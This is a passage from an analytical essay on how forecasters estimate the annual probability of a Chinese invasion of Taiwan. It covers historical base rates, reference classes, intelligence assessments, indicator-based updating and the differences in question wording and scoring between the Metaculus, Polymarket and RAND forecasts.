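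All the attempts fell within a decade, so none of these averages describes any period well. The targets were also much easier to attack than Taiwan itself. Kinmen is two miles from the mainland city of Xiamen, according to the US State Department's history *The Taiwan Straits Crises*. The American defence treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but not the islands close to the mainland. An essay from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that this gap made shelling those islands far less risky for Mao Zedong, and that the 1958 crisis would not have happened if the treaty had covered them. In 1955 China had no plan to invade Taiwan itself, according to Zuljan. These cases support a higher estimate for an attack on Kinmen or Pratas than for a landing on the main island.

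Researchers who compile lists of wars also have to decide what to count. Correlates of War's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat between organised forces and at least 1,000 battle deaths among combatants within twelve months. The project's list includes both Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. By Laplace's rule, two wars in 76 years give an annual probability of 3.8%, but this is the probability of a war that meets the project's definition, not of an invasion. The Polynational War Memorial, another catalogue of wars, lists four episodes of conflict between the two governments, in 1949, 1950, 1954 and 1958.

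The lists disagree about the dates and death toll of a single crisis. Zuljan dates the first Taiwan Strait crisis from September 1954 to April 1955 and puts the deaths at 2,370. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a rival dataset that groups related incidents into longer confrontations. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a university course page that reproduces an early version of that dataset, dates the end of the same crisis to June 1957 and puts the deaths at between 7,001 and 12,040. It gives the start as 1953 in one place and 1950 in another. Anyone who calculates a base rate from such lists adopts these choices, usually without noticing.

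### Learning from other wars

The other way to find events is to look beyond Taiwan. A forecaster picks a set of comparable cases, known as a reference class, and calculates how often they led to an invasion. Several classes seem reasonable, and the invasion rate differs among them.

In a research review cited by War on the Rocks, Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans found that 85% of fatal military conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. This shows that territorial disputes are dangerous, but a base rate for Taiwan would have to be the share of territorial disputes that turn into conflicts. That share could be tiny, since many disputes go decades without fighting.

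Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counted 175 attempts at conquest worldwide between 1918 and 2024, or 1.6 a year, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's announcement of his book *Taking Territory*. Turning this into a rate for one dispute requires the number of disputes open in a typical year. The rate for each dispute would be 1.6% a year if 100 were open, or 0.8% if 200 were.

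Most of those attempts since 1945 were very different from an invasion of Taiwan. Altman finds that states now more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war over it, and that attempts to take whole countries have become rare. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) traces many of the small seizures to officers trying to advance their careers, an explanation that would not apply to an operation as large as a landing on Taiwan. Altman's cases are a better comparison for a seizure of Pratas than for an invasion of the main island. For the main island, they suggest an annual rate below 1%, unless Taiwan is much more dangerous than the average dispute, which it probably is.

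A narrower class contains only powerful states that might want to absorb a whole neighbour. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, two years after both states were founded. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, 29 years after Kuwait's independence. Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, about 30 years after Ukraine's independence. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls that attack an outlier among recent violations because it was an attempt to capture an entire country. Adding Taiwan's 76 years without an invasion gives three invasions in about 137 years, or 2.2% a year. This rough rate is biased upwards because, apart from Taiwan, it includes only pairs of states where an invasion happened. Guatemala, for example, claimed Belize for decades and never invaded, and including such pairs would add years but no invasions. A fair count would need a list of all such claims, compiled without regard to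 how they ended.

Large landings from the sea are rarer still. The course page lists three wars since 1945 in which attackers landed from the sea to take territory: Suez in 1956, Cyprus in 1974 and the Falklands in 1982. The list covers only wars between states, so it leaves out Indonesia's invasion of East Timor in 1975 and the capture of Hainan. Including both makes five landings in 80 years, or about 6% a year for the entire world. A forecaster who gives Taiwan 6.5% is saying that the island now faces about as much annual risk of a seaborne invasion as the whole world has averaged since 1945. That is a strong claim, but it could be true because few other places have a large navy practising to invade them.

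China's own record of wars is the last candidate. On the course page's list, China was a main combatant in five wars that began after 1949: Korea, the two fights over the Taiwan Strait islands, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. Five in 76 years is 6.6% a year, almost the same as the higher estimate for Taiwan, but that rate covers wars against anyone, and only two of the five were against Taiwan. None of the five began after 1979. For the 46 years since then, Laplace's rule gives 2.1% a year for any war of this size, and the rate for a war against Taiwan must be lower.

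More sophisticated statistics still require a choice of which cases are comparable. The usual tool for estimating the chance of war between two countries is logistic regression, which relates past wars to features such as distance, alliances and relative strength. Gary King and Langche Zeng's 2001 paper *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* showed that the method tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the data contain only a few of them. Nearly all the information comes from the wars, so adding ten more could change the estimate far more than adding a thousand peaceful pairs of countries. King and Zeng offered a correction, but it requires at least some events, and the record contains no landings on Taiwan by the People's Republic. Fitted to that record alone, the model would give a risk of practically zero. A modeller would have to add wars from other countries, and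 so would have to decide which countries are comparable. Few cases combine a nuclear-armed claimant, a sea crossing and a possible American defence.

### Does it matter that China could not have invaded?

The most serious objection to all these calculations is that China lacked the means to invade for most of the period. Zuljan writes that an invasion of Taiwan in 1958 was "extremely remote so long as the US Navy was present". If China could not invade, the lack of an invasion is not evidence of restraint. China's forces have grown much stronger since then, which is the main reason forecasters in von Sydow's review think the risk is rising.

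The objection is a good answer to the 0.6% figure, because that calculation assumed the same risk in every year. Someone who puts today's risk at 6.5% can consistently believe that it was close to zero until recently, so the long peace before then doesn't count against that estimate.

The old years are still useful evidence, though. Military weakness has not always held China back. In a brief for ICDS, an Estonian research institute, Urmas Hõbepappel points out that Mao sent light infantry into Korea against much stronger American forces in 1950, and that China fought India in 1962, just after the worst man-made famine in history. Hõbepappel adds that an immediate threat to China's security, real or perceived, triggered both decisions. These wars show that China might attack before it is ready if it sees such a threat, but they offer much less guidance about an invasion it could choose to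 postpone. Some of what protected Taiwan in the past also remains, including the sea crossing and the possibility that the United States would fight.

We can therefore give the older years partial weight. If we count each year before 2013 as half a year of evidence, the 76 years shrink to 44.5, and Laplace's rule gives 2.2%. Counting each as a quarter of a year gives 3.3%, and counting each as a tenth gives 4.7%. The estimate reaches 6.7% only if we ignore everything before 2013, though most of that figure comes from Laplace's uniform prior. Jeffreys' prior would give 3.6%.

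Forecasters who use base rates adjust them for current conditions. Chivers's superforecasters started from the long peace, then adjusted for China's growing strength, Taiwan's weak defences and the enormous risk a war would pose to Beijing. Their estimates for a conflict that kills at least 100 people within five years ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%. That median is equivalent to 3% a year, for an event much broader than an invasion. A forecaster who defends 6.5% a year for a landing on the main island has to make a larger adjustment than they did and support it with evidence about what has changed.

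## How do forecasters adjust for China's capability, intentions and timing?

A base rate treats next year as a typical year from a long series. Forecasters adjust it by asking what makes next year different and how much each difference should count. Few people who estimate the risk to Taiwan show this step, but the six anonymous superforecasters whose work Chivers described in July 2021 did.

### Six forecasters in 2021

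The group estimated the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. No such conflict occurred. They raised their estimate above the base rate for several reasons. China was catching up with the United States militarily, was serious about taking the island and sounded more aggressive than before. Taiwan had spent heavily on American equipment such as fighter jets, which one forecaster expected Chinese missiles to destroy on the ground. American forces had organised around the War on Terror, and American voters might not accept casualties for Taiwan.

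Other considerations lowered the forecasters' estimates. A war would be a huge gamble for Beijing, the United States was still stronger in the short term, and China could wait until the middle of the century. One of the six forecasters thought every Chinese leader had an incentive to leave such a risky venture to a successor.

The result was the 14% median mentioned earlier. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would have given about 7% for a landing over the same five years. The reasons for and against therefore at most doubled the figure, and part of the increase comes from asking about a broader event than a landing. Chivers doesn't say how much any single reason changed the estimate, so we know only whether each one raised or lowered it.

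The group also made conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. They estimated that if China invaded, there was an 83% chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid and about a 75% chance that it would try to sink the invasion ships. They gave China a 57% chance of winning a war that broke out before 2026, and a 66% chance of winning one that broke out between 2031 and 2035.

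The 57% looks high for a group that called war a huge gamble. One forecaster explained that China would not start a hopeless war, so any war it did start would probably be one it could win. The figure applies to wars Beijing chooses to start, and an invasion on a random date would have worse odds. A leader who expects the odds to rise to 66% in ten years also has a reason not to attack now.

### What China's forces can do

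Most claims about timing stem from China's military goal for 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. The Pentagon traces the goal to an internal meeting of China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, in late 2019. Beijing announced it in October 2020, but only as a vague call for faster modernisation. The Pentagon thinks the goal actually requires China to be able to win a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses even if the United States joins in, to have enough nuclear and other weapons to restrain American involvement, and to discourage other countries from taking advantage. Having these abilities by 2027 wouldn't commit China to using them that year. The same programme has further targets for 2035 and 2049.

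In 2021 Admiral Davidson, who then commanded US forces in the region, warned a Senate committee of a threat within six years. He said China might speed up its ambition to replace American leadership and that Taiwan was one of its goals. His warning made 2027 famous in Washington. People began to call the period up to then the "Davidson window", and many treated the end of it as an invasion date. In November 2026 Davidson said he hoped he had been wrong, according to *2027「戴維森窗口」將至 戴維森：「希望我是錯的」* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. He added that if there was no war, the precautions he and others had urged would have worked, and on that reading peace can't count as evidence against his warning.

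*China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman 2026) quotes William Burns, then director of the CIA, as saying in 2023 that US intelligence knew Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade successfully by 2027. Burns stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. China has never publicly confirmed the order. An order to prepare is evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a leader who only wanted a believable threat would also give it.

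Shipping is the most obvious physical limit. The Pentagon judges that the Chinese navy almost certainly lacks the transport for a large landing, and sees no sign that it is building many more tank landing ships or medium landing craft. In 1944 American planners considered taking Taiwan from just under 100,000 Japanese troops, but President Roosevelt chose other targets. *Rethinking the Threat*, a Stimson Center study (Grazier, Siebens and Rawlins, 2025), reports that the plan called for more than 424,000 people and over 4,000 ships and landing craft.

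China is trying to fill the gap in other ways. Janes, a defence intelligence company, says in its *Warning intelligence report* (2025) that the PLA tested landing barges off China's southern coast in March 2025. According to the Washington Times (2026), China has also shown that it can use civilian ferries and special bridging vessels to get forces ashore. In August 2025 the PLA held a large amphibious exercise opposite Taiwan. *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, describes the exercise as combining scale and realism in a way not seen before. Owning ferries is weak evidence of intent, since China would have them anyway, but rehearsing landings with them is stronger evidence.

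Xi has removed much of his high command. The Central Military Commission used to have seven members and now has two active ones, including Xi, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. China has also investigated senior commanders including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027*. In March 2026, Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* that by purging its top officers the leadership had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

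Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, points out that the Pentagon expects the purges to reduce readiness now but thinks they may eventually produce a more disciplined and capable force. A forecaster who accepts both judgments should lower the estimates for 2026 and 2027 and perhaps raise those for the early 2030s.

### What Beijing wants and what it expects

Forecasters can count ships in satellite images, but their evidence about intentions consists mostly of speeches and guesses about private views. The Pentagon noted that the phrase "peaceful unification" had appeared in only one of the Chinese government's last five annual work reports. A line about promoting the peaceful development of cross-strait relations was also dropped at a 2025 conference on Taiwan policy, but Xi used much the same line in a speech in late September 2026. Forecasters who raised their estimates when the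 line disappeared should have lowered them when it returned, and neither change should have been large.

US intelligence agencies think Beijing would prefer to unify with Taiwan without force. Ann Kowalewski, writing for the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, finds their assessment unsurprising because China has long said the same while keeping up its pressure on the island. Hardly anyone disputes this preference, but it does little to show whether the probability of an invasion is closer to 1% or 6.5%, because the risk depends on what Xi would do if he decided that peaceful methods had failed.

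Taiwan's election in January 2028 could affect that decision. Some Chinese officials hope it will bring in a government more open to Beijing, and as long as they have that hope, they lose little by waiting. American officials who think a win for Lai's party would increase the danger worry most about Lai himself winning, and one told Reuters that 2028 would then become "pretty sporty".

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk after the election is 8% if Lai's party wins and 2% if it loses, and that each result is equally likely. Today's forecast for the year after the election is then the average, 5%. On election night the forecast will rise to 8% or fall to 2%, though nothing in China will have changed, so a forecaster who moves from 5% to 2% has not necessarily made a mistake.

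The expected American response has become harder to estimate since 2021. The superforecasters gave their 83% estimate before Trump cast doubt on the American commitment in 2026. A former American commander quoted in The Star's *Washington's transactional Taiwan policy puts Indo-Pacific at risk, ex-US officials warn* (2026) thinks the United States has never been in a weaker position in the western Pacific. But Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in 2025 that Japan could respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The useful number for forecasting an invasion is Beijing's own estimate of the probability of American intervention, which could be far from 83% in either direction.

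Trump also says that Xi promised not to attack during Trump's presidency, which Beijing has never confirmed. A forecaster who believed the promise completely would put almost all the risk after January 2029.

The economic cost of an invasion lowers the estimate. China exported $3.41 trillion of goods in 2023, according to Grazier and colleagues. It also depends on imported soybeans, most of which come by sea from Brazil. A war in the strait would disrupt shipping and probably bring sanctions. Hsiao believes that development is the leadership's top priority and that Beijing sees the cost of an invasion as too high in the near term.

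### How judgments moved during 2026

In their annual threat assessment, published on 18 March, the US intelligence agencies said they thought Beijing had no fixed timeline for unification and no current plan to invade in 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). They also believed that Chinese officials recognised a "high risk of failure" in a landing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that this contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns said in 2023. The assessment is consistent with Burns's actual remarks, which were about readiness.

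In the Reuters report of 1 October, the officials who had come to think an invasion before 2028 unlikely said this was because the anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's election. One said too many pieces were not yet in place for what would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

The armed forces kept using the date anyway. On 27 October General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said that the Davidson window was still relevant to his command. He meant it as a deadline for American forces to be ready, not as a prediction, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report. Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the original testimony.

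In the most recent statement, on 5 December, Admiral Sam Paparo, the top American commander in the Pacific, said China was growing more confident that it could take Taiwan. He said it had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. Paparo has always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by" date. In his view, the PLA has long kept itself ready for a war it felt forced to fight and is now preparing for a war of choice.

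These officials disagree about China's recent exercises. Paparo said the 2026 training was the largest ever and that the previous record was set in 2025. The official who spoke to Reuters described the 2025 exercises as smaller and less threatening than those of previous years, with only a modest recovery in 2026. They may have been describing different exercises, such as landing rehearsals on the Chinese coast and shows of force around Taiwan. A forecaster who treats all the exercises as a single piece of evidence could therefore raise or lower the estimate depending on which official they read.

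Commanders also have a reason to overstate the danger, since they want money for ships and missiles, while the intelligence agencies work for a president who plays it down and may be inclined to do the same. Either group may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to give both assessments slightly less weight.

Taken at face value, the 2026 statements mostly change when an invasion might happen. A forecaster might have started the year at 4% for each year from 2027 to 2031, or 18.5% over the five years. If the officials persuade this forecaster to cut 2027 to 1% but raise each of the next four years to 5%, the five-year total rises slightly, to 19.4%. To lower that total, the forecaster would need evidence that an invasion has become less likely overall, not just that it has been delayed.

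### Does waiting help Beijing?

Grazier and colleagues make the fullest case for a low estimate. They argue that an invasion would risk nuclear war, endanger the Communist Party's hold on power and damage the economy, and that these dangers alone make one highly unlikely. They also point to military obstacles, citing a count of only 14 beaches suitable for a landing. Most of the land behind Taiwan's beaches is dense city or rice paddy, where tanks sink, so an invading army would have to keep to the roads. Defenders could stop a column by destroying its lead vehicle or a bridge on its route.

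The three authors consider the military argument their weakest, because leaders can overcome most obstacles if they are willing to accept the losses. The political and economic consequences only deter a leader who estimates them correctly, and the authors compare Xi's gamble with Putin's in Ukraine, where such consequences did not deter Putin. Some of their evidence about Chinese opinion is also thin. Protests, mostly by workers and property owners, rose 27% between 2023 and 2024, but unhappiness about pay and housing doesn't show how people would react to a war over Taiwan. Still, obstacles such as mountains and nuclear weapons will remain in 2035, so this is a good argument for an annual probability that is low and doesn't rise over time.

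In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Ningrong Liu (2026) argues that construction in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, is hard to reconcile with plans to fight a war there soon. People in Fujian expected war when Liu was growing up there, but the province is now building railways, industrial parks and an international airport three kilometres from Kinmen. Janes' analysts, however, would raise their estimate if China expanded its bases in the region together with the transport links leading to them. A new railway can serve both civilian and military purposes, so it is poor evidence for either view.

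Others think that waiting would hurt Beijing and that the danger is therefore greatest now. The Air University analysis, for example, found Xi worse off on 11 of 13 factors if he waited. Davidson's list of improvements since 2021 gives this view some support: Taiwan has extended conscription to a year, Japan has raised its defence spending from 1% to 2% of GDP, and the United States has put medium-range missiles in the Philippines. China's fighting-age population is also shrinking. Grazier and colleagues treat that as a reason for caution, because so many Chinese soldiers are only children, but it could equally be a reason to hurry.

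This argument holds only if Taiwan and its partners are improving faster than the PLA. Paparo's figures on new ships and missiles suggest otherwise, as do the superforecasters' higher odds of a Chinese victory in the 2030s. If the balance is moving towards China, Xi does better to wait, at least until his own time in power runs short.

The officials who worry about 2028 and after can point out that several of the current reasons for calm are temporary, even if China's window of opportunity isn't closing. Taiwan votes in January 2028, Hsiao's two years run out that March, Americans vote in November, and Trump leaves office the following January. If these temporary conditions are holding Beijing back, the risk could rise sharply within about a year, but if the main restraints are geography, trade and nuclear weapons, it should be about the same in 2029 as in 2026. This disagreement matters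 more for a ten-year forecast than anything Beijing is likely to do in the next few months.

### Lists of indicators

Some analysts make their adjustments more systematic by deciding in advance what to watch. Janes uses 11 indicators to estimate how likely China is to invade within six to 12 months. In December 2024, its *Warning intelligence report* (Casals, Nath and Sarkar, 2024) put the chance at 5%. The analysts checked satellite images of 63 military sites in the command that faces Taiwan and found significant expansion at eight, but no build-up of troops. They saw four amphibious drills, all by brigade-sized units. China had issued no mobilisation orders and held no extra recruitment drives, and Taiwan had not held any unusual civil defence drills.

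In July 2025 Janes raised the figure to 7%. It cited a PLA video that called President Lai a parasite, exercises that used mock-ups of Taiwan's gas terminals, and China's tests of the landing barges. The most urgent signs were still missing, and the number of expanding sites was again eight out of 63. Janes also cited the fact that more of the forces needed for a blockade were joining the drills. That is better evidence for a blockade than for a landing, though the two would overlap.

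The public versions list the evidence and then state a percentage, with no formula connecting them. The period, "six to 12 months", is also imprecise. A 7% chance is 7% a year if the period is 12 months, but 13.5% a year if it is six. This ambiguity affects the annual probability more than the change from 5% to 7% does.

There is a standard way to work out how much an indicator should count. Divide the probability of seeing it if an invasion is coming by the probability of seeing it if one isn't. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Then multiply the odds of an invasion by it:

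new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose China would be 90% likely to test landing barges if it were going to invade within the year, and 60% likely if it weren't, because it wants the ability either way. Seeing a test would then multiply the odds of invasion by 90/60, or 1.5. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19, so it would rise to odds of about 1 to 12.7, or 7.3%. One ambiguous sign like this would be enough to explain all of Janes' increase.

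Raising the probability from 1% to 6.5% requires multiplying the odds by 6.9. A single mobilisation order might do it, since China would rarely issue one without meaning to fight. Weak signs would do it only if each one added new information. Insulting videos, bigger drills and more coast guard patrols can all follow from one decision to punish Lai for a speech, and a forecaster who treats them as independent then counts that decision several times. If all 11 indicators had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 86 and turn 1% into 47%.

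The absence of warning signs is also evidence. Grazier and colleagues think China would have almost no chance of hiding preparations for an invasion from satellites and patrols. If so, the absence of massed troops and ships is strong evidence against an invasion in the next month or two, but weak evidence about 2029, because those preparations wouldn't be visible yet. Frequent exercises may also be making the signs harder to read. The Pentagon says the PLA can now challenge Taiwan with minimal warning, and Taiwan's 2025 war games simulated a Chinese drill that turned into a full attack.

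### Multiplying the steps

The other formal method is to break an invasion into steps that must all happen. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first step, then of each later step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. The table shows an example for a single year, using figures invented for illustration.

| Step | Lower answer | Higher answer |
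|---|---|---|
| Beijing decides to use major force against Taiwan | 10% | 18% |
| If so, it chooses a landing over a blockade or strikes alone | 25% | 45% |
| If so, it goes through with the landing | 40% | 75% |
| All three | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Each of the three answers less than doubles between the columns, but the result is six times as high. Using an answer halfway between the columns at every step gives 2.8%. At each step, it would be hard to tell from the evidence which of the two answers is closer to the truth. For example, on the choice between a landing and something less, the Pentagon admits that it doesn't know whether Beijing has judged its other options workable. Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025) notes that the Pentagon also didn't assess what would make a blockade succeed or fail.

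People often forget the "if so", which makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps. The intelligence agencies judge that a landing carries a high risk of failure, but they are describing the PLA as it is now. If Xi had already decided on force and chosen a landing, he would probably have seen something that persuaded him it could work, such as a successful exercise or an American president ruling out fighting. The chance of his going through with it would then be higher than today's readiness suggests. The same effect made the superforecasters' 57% look high.

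The steps also have to describe the same event. The superforecasters' 14% was for any conflict with 100 deaths, while their 83% for American involvement assumed an invasion. Multiplying the two therefore doesn't give a valid 11.6% chance of American involvement in a war over Taiwan, because the United States might well stay out of a lesser conflict, such as a clash over Pratas.

A single chain of probabilities covers only one route to an invasion. The one in the table starts with a deliberate choice by Beijing, so it leaves out a collision at sea that escalates or a declaration of independence that Beijing feels it must answer. If such a crisis had a 2% chance of happening in a year and a 25% chance of ending in a landing, it would add about half a percentage point, raising the lower estimate from 1% to 1.5%. Adding steps to a chain also lowers the final probability. Seven steps at 70% each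 multiply to about 8%, so someone who keeps adding things that must go right for Beijing can reach almost any low number, even if each estimate is reasonable.

Writing the steps down shows how far apart two forecasters are. Someone who accepts the lower column can't reach 6% by changing only the probability that Beijing would choose a landing, because even certainty on that step gives only 4%. Certainty that Beijing would go through with it gives 2.5%. To reach 6% by changing only the first step, they would have to believe that Beijing has a 60% chance of deciding on major force every year.

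## Why do forecasts of what seems the same event differ?

Two forecasters who agree about China can still publish different numbers. They may be answering questions with different rules or deadlines, and a trader can have good reasons to trade at a price that differs from the probability they believe. Only the gap that remains after accounting for these factors reflects disagreement about China.

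### What each question counts

The best-known questions about an invasion describe three different events. The Metaculus question, as a trader quotes it on Manifold, requires China to have deployed at least 1,000 PLA personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. Polymarket's rule, which Struct reproduces, sets no minimum force. It requires only that China begin an offensive intended to control any portion of Taiwan's territory, apart from uninhabited islands. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts any attempt, even a failed one, to land on the main island or blockade it with ships or planes. It also counts an attack in which a weapon hits a target there, but not a cyberattack.

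The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| What happens | Metaculus | Polymarket | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PLA captures Kinmen and stops | Almost certainly no | Yes | No |
| The PLA captures Pratas, which has a garrison but no permanent residents | No | Disputable | No |
| A missile hits an air base on the main island | No | Only as part of an attempt to take territory | Yes |
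| China blockades the main island without landing | No | Only as part of an attempt to take territory | Yes |
| 500 troops land to seize a port on the main island, and lose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defenders sink the invasion fleet before it lands | Disputable | Yes | Yes |

If the PLA captured Kinmen tomorrow and went no further, a Polymarket contract bought for nine cents would pay a dollar, but RAND's question would stay open, and Metaculus's almost certainly would too. Metaculus's rule depends partly on the purpose of the deployment, so there would be a little room for argument if Beijing announced that Kinmen was its first step towards the main island. Newspapers could accurately report that a market on the invasion of Taiwan had paid out while forecasters elsewhere still put the chance of an invasion well below 100%.

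An invasion that fails at sea is also hard to classify. Most people would say China had tried to invade, but it is unclear whether troops who drowned on the way would count as deployed to Taiwan. This case is plausible, since Chivers's superforecasters thought the United States would probably try to sink the ships.

Some of the people betting don't know the rules. On Manifold, one trader asked whether a massive, successful blockade would count, another asked about Kinmen, and a third complained that the uncertainty made it hard to judge a fair price. At one point the market's description linked to a Metaculus question that no longer existed, so anyone who bet without finding the replacement was relying on the title alone.

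Wording probably explains some of the gap between Polymarket and Metaculus. Polymarket's price in April 2026 converted to 12% a year, while the Metaculus forecast from November 2025 converted to 4.9% a year for 2026 and 2027. If the outlying islands accounted for the whole difference, the chance of an attack on them that was not part of an invasion would have to be 7.5% a year. The historical count of attempts on any inhabited territory gave about 5% a year when it included the crises of the 1950s, and 1.4% when it started in 1959. A couple of percentage points therefore seems a more reasonable allowance for the difference in wording.

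The difference in wording makes the gap between the RAND and Metaculus forecasts harder to explain. RAND's question is broader, so its forecast should be higher, but it is less than half of Metaculus's.

### One question, several annual rates

Forecasts for several deadlines contain a separate annual rate for each interval between them. If "earlier" and "later" are the cumulative probabilities for two deadlines, the rate between them is:

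forward rate = 1 − ((1 − later) ÷ (1 − earlier))^(1/years between)

This is how the Metaculus forecasts of 5%, 20%, 30% and 41% imply 8.2% a year for 2026 and 2027, 6.5% for 2028 and 2029, and 3.4% for 2030 to 2034. Those forecasts date from July 2025 at the latest. They are probably the crowd's, although the casens question listed them under the heading "My Prediction" and gave no number of forecasters. The site was inviting the viewer to make a prediction, which suggests that the viewer hadn't yet made one, and a reading from earlier in 2025 has the same heading above figures attributed to 606 forecasters.

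In that earlier reading, casens' question stood at 25% for an invasion before 2030 and 35% before 2035. The formula converts these to roughly 5.6% a year up to the end of 2029 and 2.8% a year for the five years after that. In the mid-November reading, when 886 people had taken part, the rate instead rises at first, from 3.1% a year for the last six and a half weeks of 2025 (a 0.4% chance over that period) to 4.9% a year for 2026 and 2027. A single question therefore produced annual rates from 2.8% to 8.2% within one year.

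The rate falls sharply after 2030 in both older readings. A forecaster who expected the 6.5% rate of 2028 and 2029 to continue would have answered 50% for 2035, not 41%. The crowd may have thought the danger would pass. But the rate can also fall because forecasters don't know what it is, even if nobody expects China to become less dangerous.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk is either 1% or 12%, with equal probability. The forecast for the first year is the average, 6.5%. If ten years then pass without an invasion, the lower rate looks much more plausible, because ten peaceful years had a 90% chance of happening at the lower rate and only a 28% chance at the higher one. The forecast for the eleventh year is therefore 3.6%. The forecaster can work this out today, so should already give the eleventh year a lower rate than the first. The same thing happens when a site averages the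 answers of people who each believe in a different constant rate.

Metaculus's forecasts for a blockade don't have this shape. In November 2025, casens' question page showed a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035, which imply 11.6% a year up to the end of 2029 and 12.9% a year afterwards. Uncertainty about the rate and a failure to think carefully about distant dates should both have lowered the later figure here too. It rose instead, which is some evidence that forecasters saw a period of special danger for a landing in particular, though only 90 people answered the blockade question and they may not be typical of the 886.

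### Why RAND's crowd was so much lower

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasters gave a 1% chance of an invasion, blockade or attack in the six months from late November 2025, or about 2% a year. Their forecasts were lower in previous years. The initiative's site usually shows whole percentages, but for some periods it also published the unrounded figures. In November 2023 the consensus was 0.33% for six months, or 0.66% a year. When that run of the question closed in April 2024, the final forecast was 0.50%, or almost exactly 1% a year. These are the clearest numerical forecasts at the bottom of the range, and they cover blockades and other attacks as well as an invasion.

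The two crowds forecast different periods, which matters if they expected the danger to rise. RAND's window ended in May 2026. If the Metaculus crowd's risk for 2026 and 2027 was spread evenly, its forecasts imply about a 2.3% chance of an invasion during RAND's window. If Metaculus forecasters instead expected early 2026 to be as quiet as late 2025, the chance over those six months falls to about 1.6%, and a rate of only 5.4% a year over the remaining 19 months brings the total to 10%. RAND's 1% could have been as high as 1.5% before rounding. On landings alone, a modest rise in danger after the spring of 2026 nearly reconciles the two forecasts.

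The Metaculus and RAND forecasts still differ on blockades. The Metaculus blockade forecast implies about a 6% chance over the same six months, while RAND's forecasters gave at most 1.5% to attacks of every kind. Most of the disagreement between the two crowds is therefore about whether China will blockade Taiwan, although people usually cite their figures in arguments about an invasion.

A short horizon doesn't always produce a low forecast. In December 2024, Janes gave a large-scale invasion a 5% chance within six to 12 months. In a forecasting period that ended about a week earlier, the consensus of 82 forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative rounded to 0%, meaning below 0.5%, for any invasion, blockade or attack within six months. Even if Janes meant the full 12 months, its forecast works out to about 2.5% per six months, at least five times the RAND figure, and for a narrower event.

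Janes and RAND's forecasters use different methods, and each method makes some answers feel more natural than others. Janes divides the probability among a set of scenarios, giving 75% in that report to continued intimidation without a military operation. An analyst who has written several pages about an invasion scenario is unlikely to assign it a probability as low as 0.5%. RAND's forecasters saw a single yes-or-no question and an explanation of Laplace's rule, which gives about 0.7% for six months.

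RAND's forecasters also had to renew their forecasts to stay in the consensus, each time after another month without an invasion. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a forecast made on 25 November 2025 expired on 25 December. One participant gave 1% in September and again in October, with the note "Maintaining forecast for now" both times.

The same site once produced a much higher forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020) defined an invasion as starting hostilities for the purpose of annexation. Its last crowd forecast, in November 2020, was 5% with under seven months left, which is equivalent to 8.9% a year. The 136 participants made 175 forecasts, so most answered only once. In 2023 and 2024, 173 people made 1,104 forecasts. The wording, the year and the participants also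 changed, so the comparison can't show how much regular updating matters.

### How forecasters earn their scores

Scoring rules might also make the two crowds' forecasts differ. RAND ranked its participants by Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an invasion as 1 and no invasion as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 if there is no invasion and 0.9409 if there is one.

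Honest forecasts get the best expected score under this rule, but only by a small margin. Someone who believes the chance is 3% and says so expects a penalty of 0.0291, and saying 0% raises that by only 0.0009, to 0.03. Forecasters therefore gain almost nothing by working out whether the chance is 0.5% or 3%. A forecaster who wants to place high on the leaderboard also has a reason to say 0%, because if the chance is 3%, that will be the best possible answer 97% of the time. In late 2024, the five most accurate participants on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question all had the same relative score, 0.0002 better than the benchmark.

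Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which makes extreme confidence riskier. If China invaded, a forecaster who had said 0.1% would receive a penalty 50% larger than one who had said 1%. Under the Brier score, the penalty would be less than 2% larger. This could keep Metaculus forecasts a little further from zero, but it can't justify moving from 1% to 5%, because forecasters get the best expected score under both rules by reporting the probability they believe.

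### Do people notice how long the period is?

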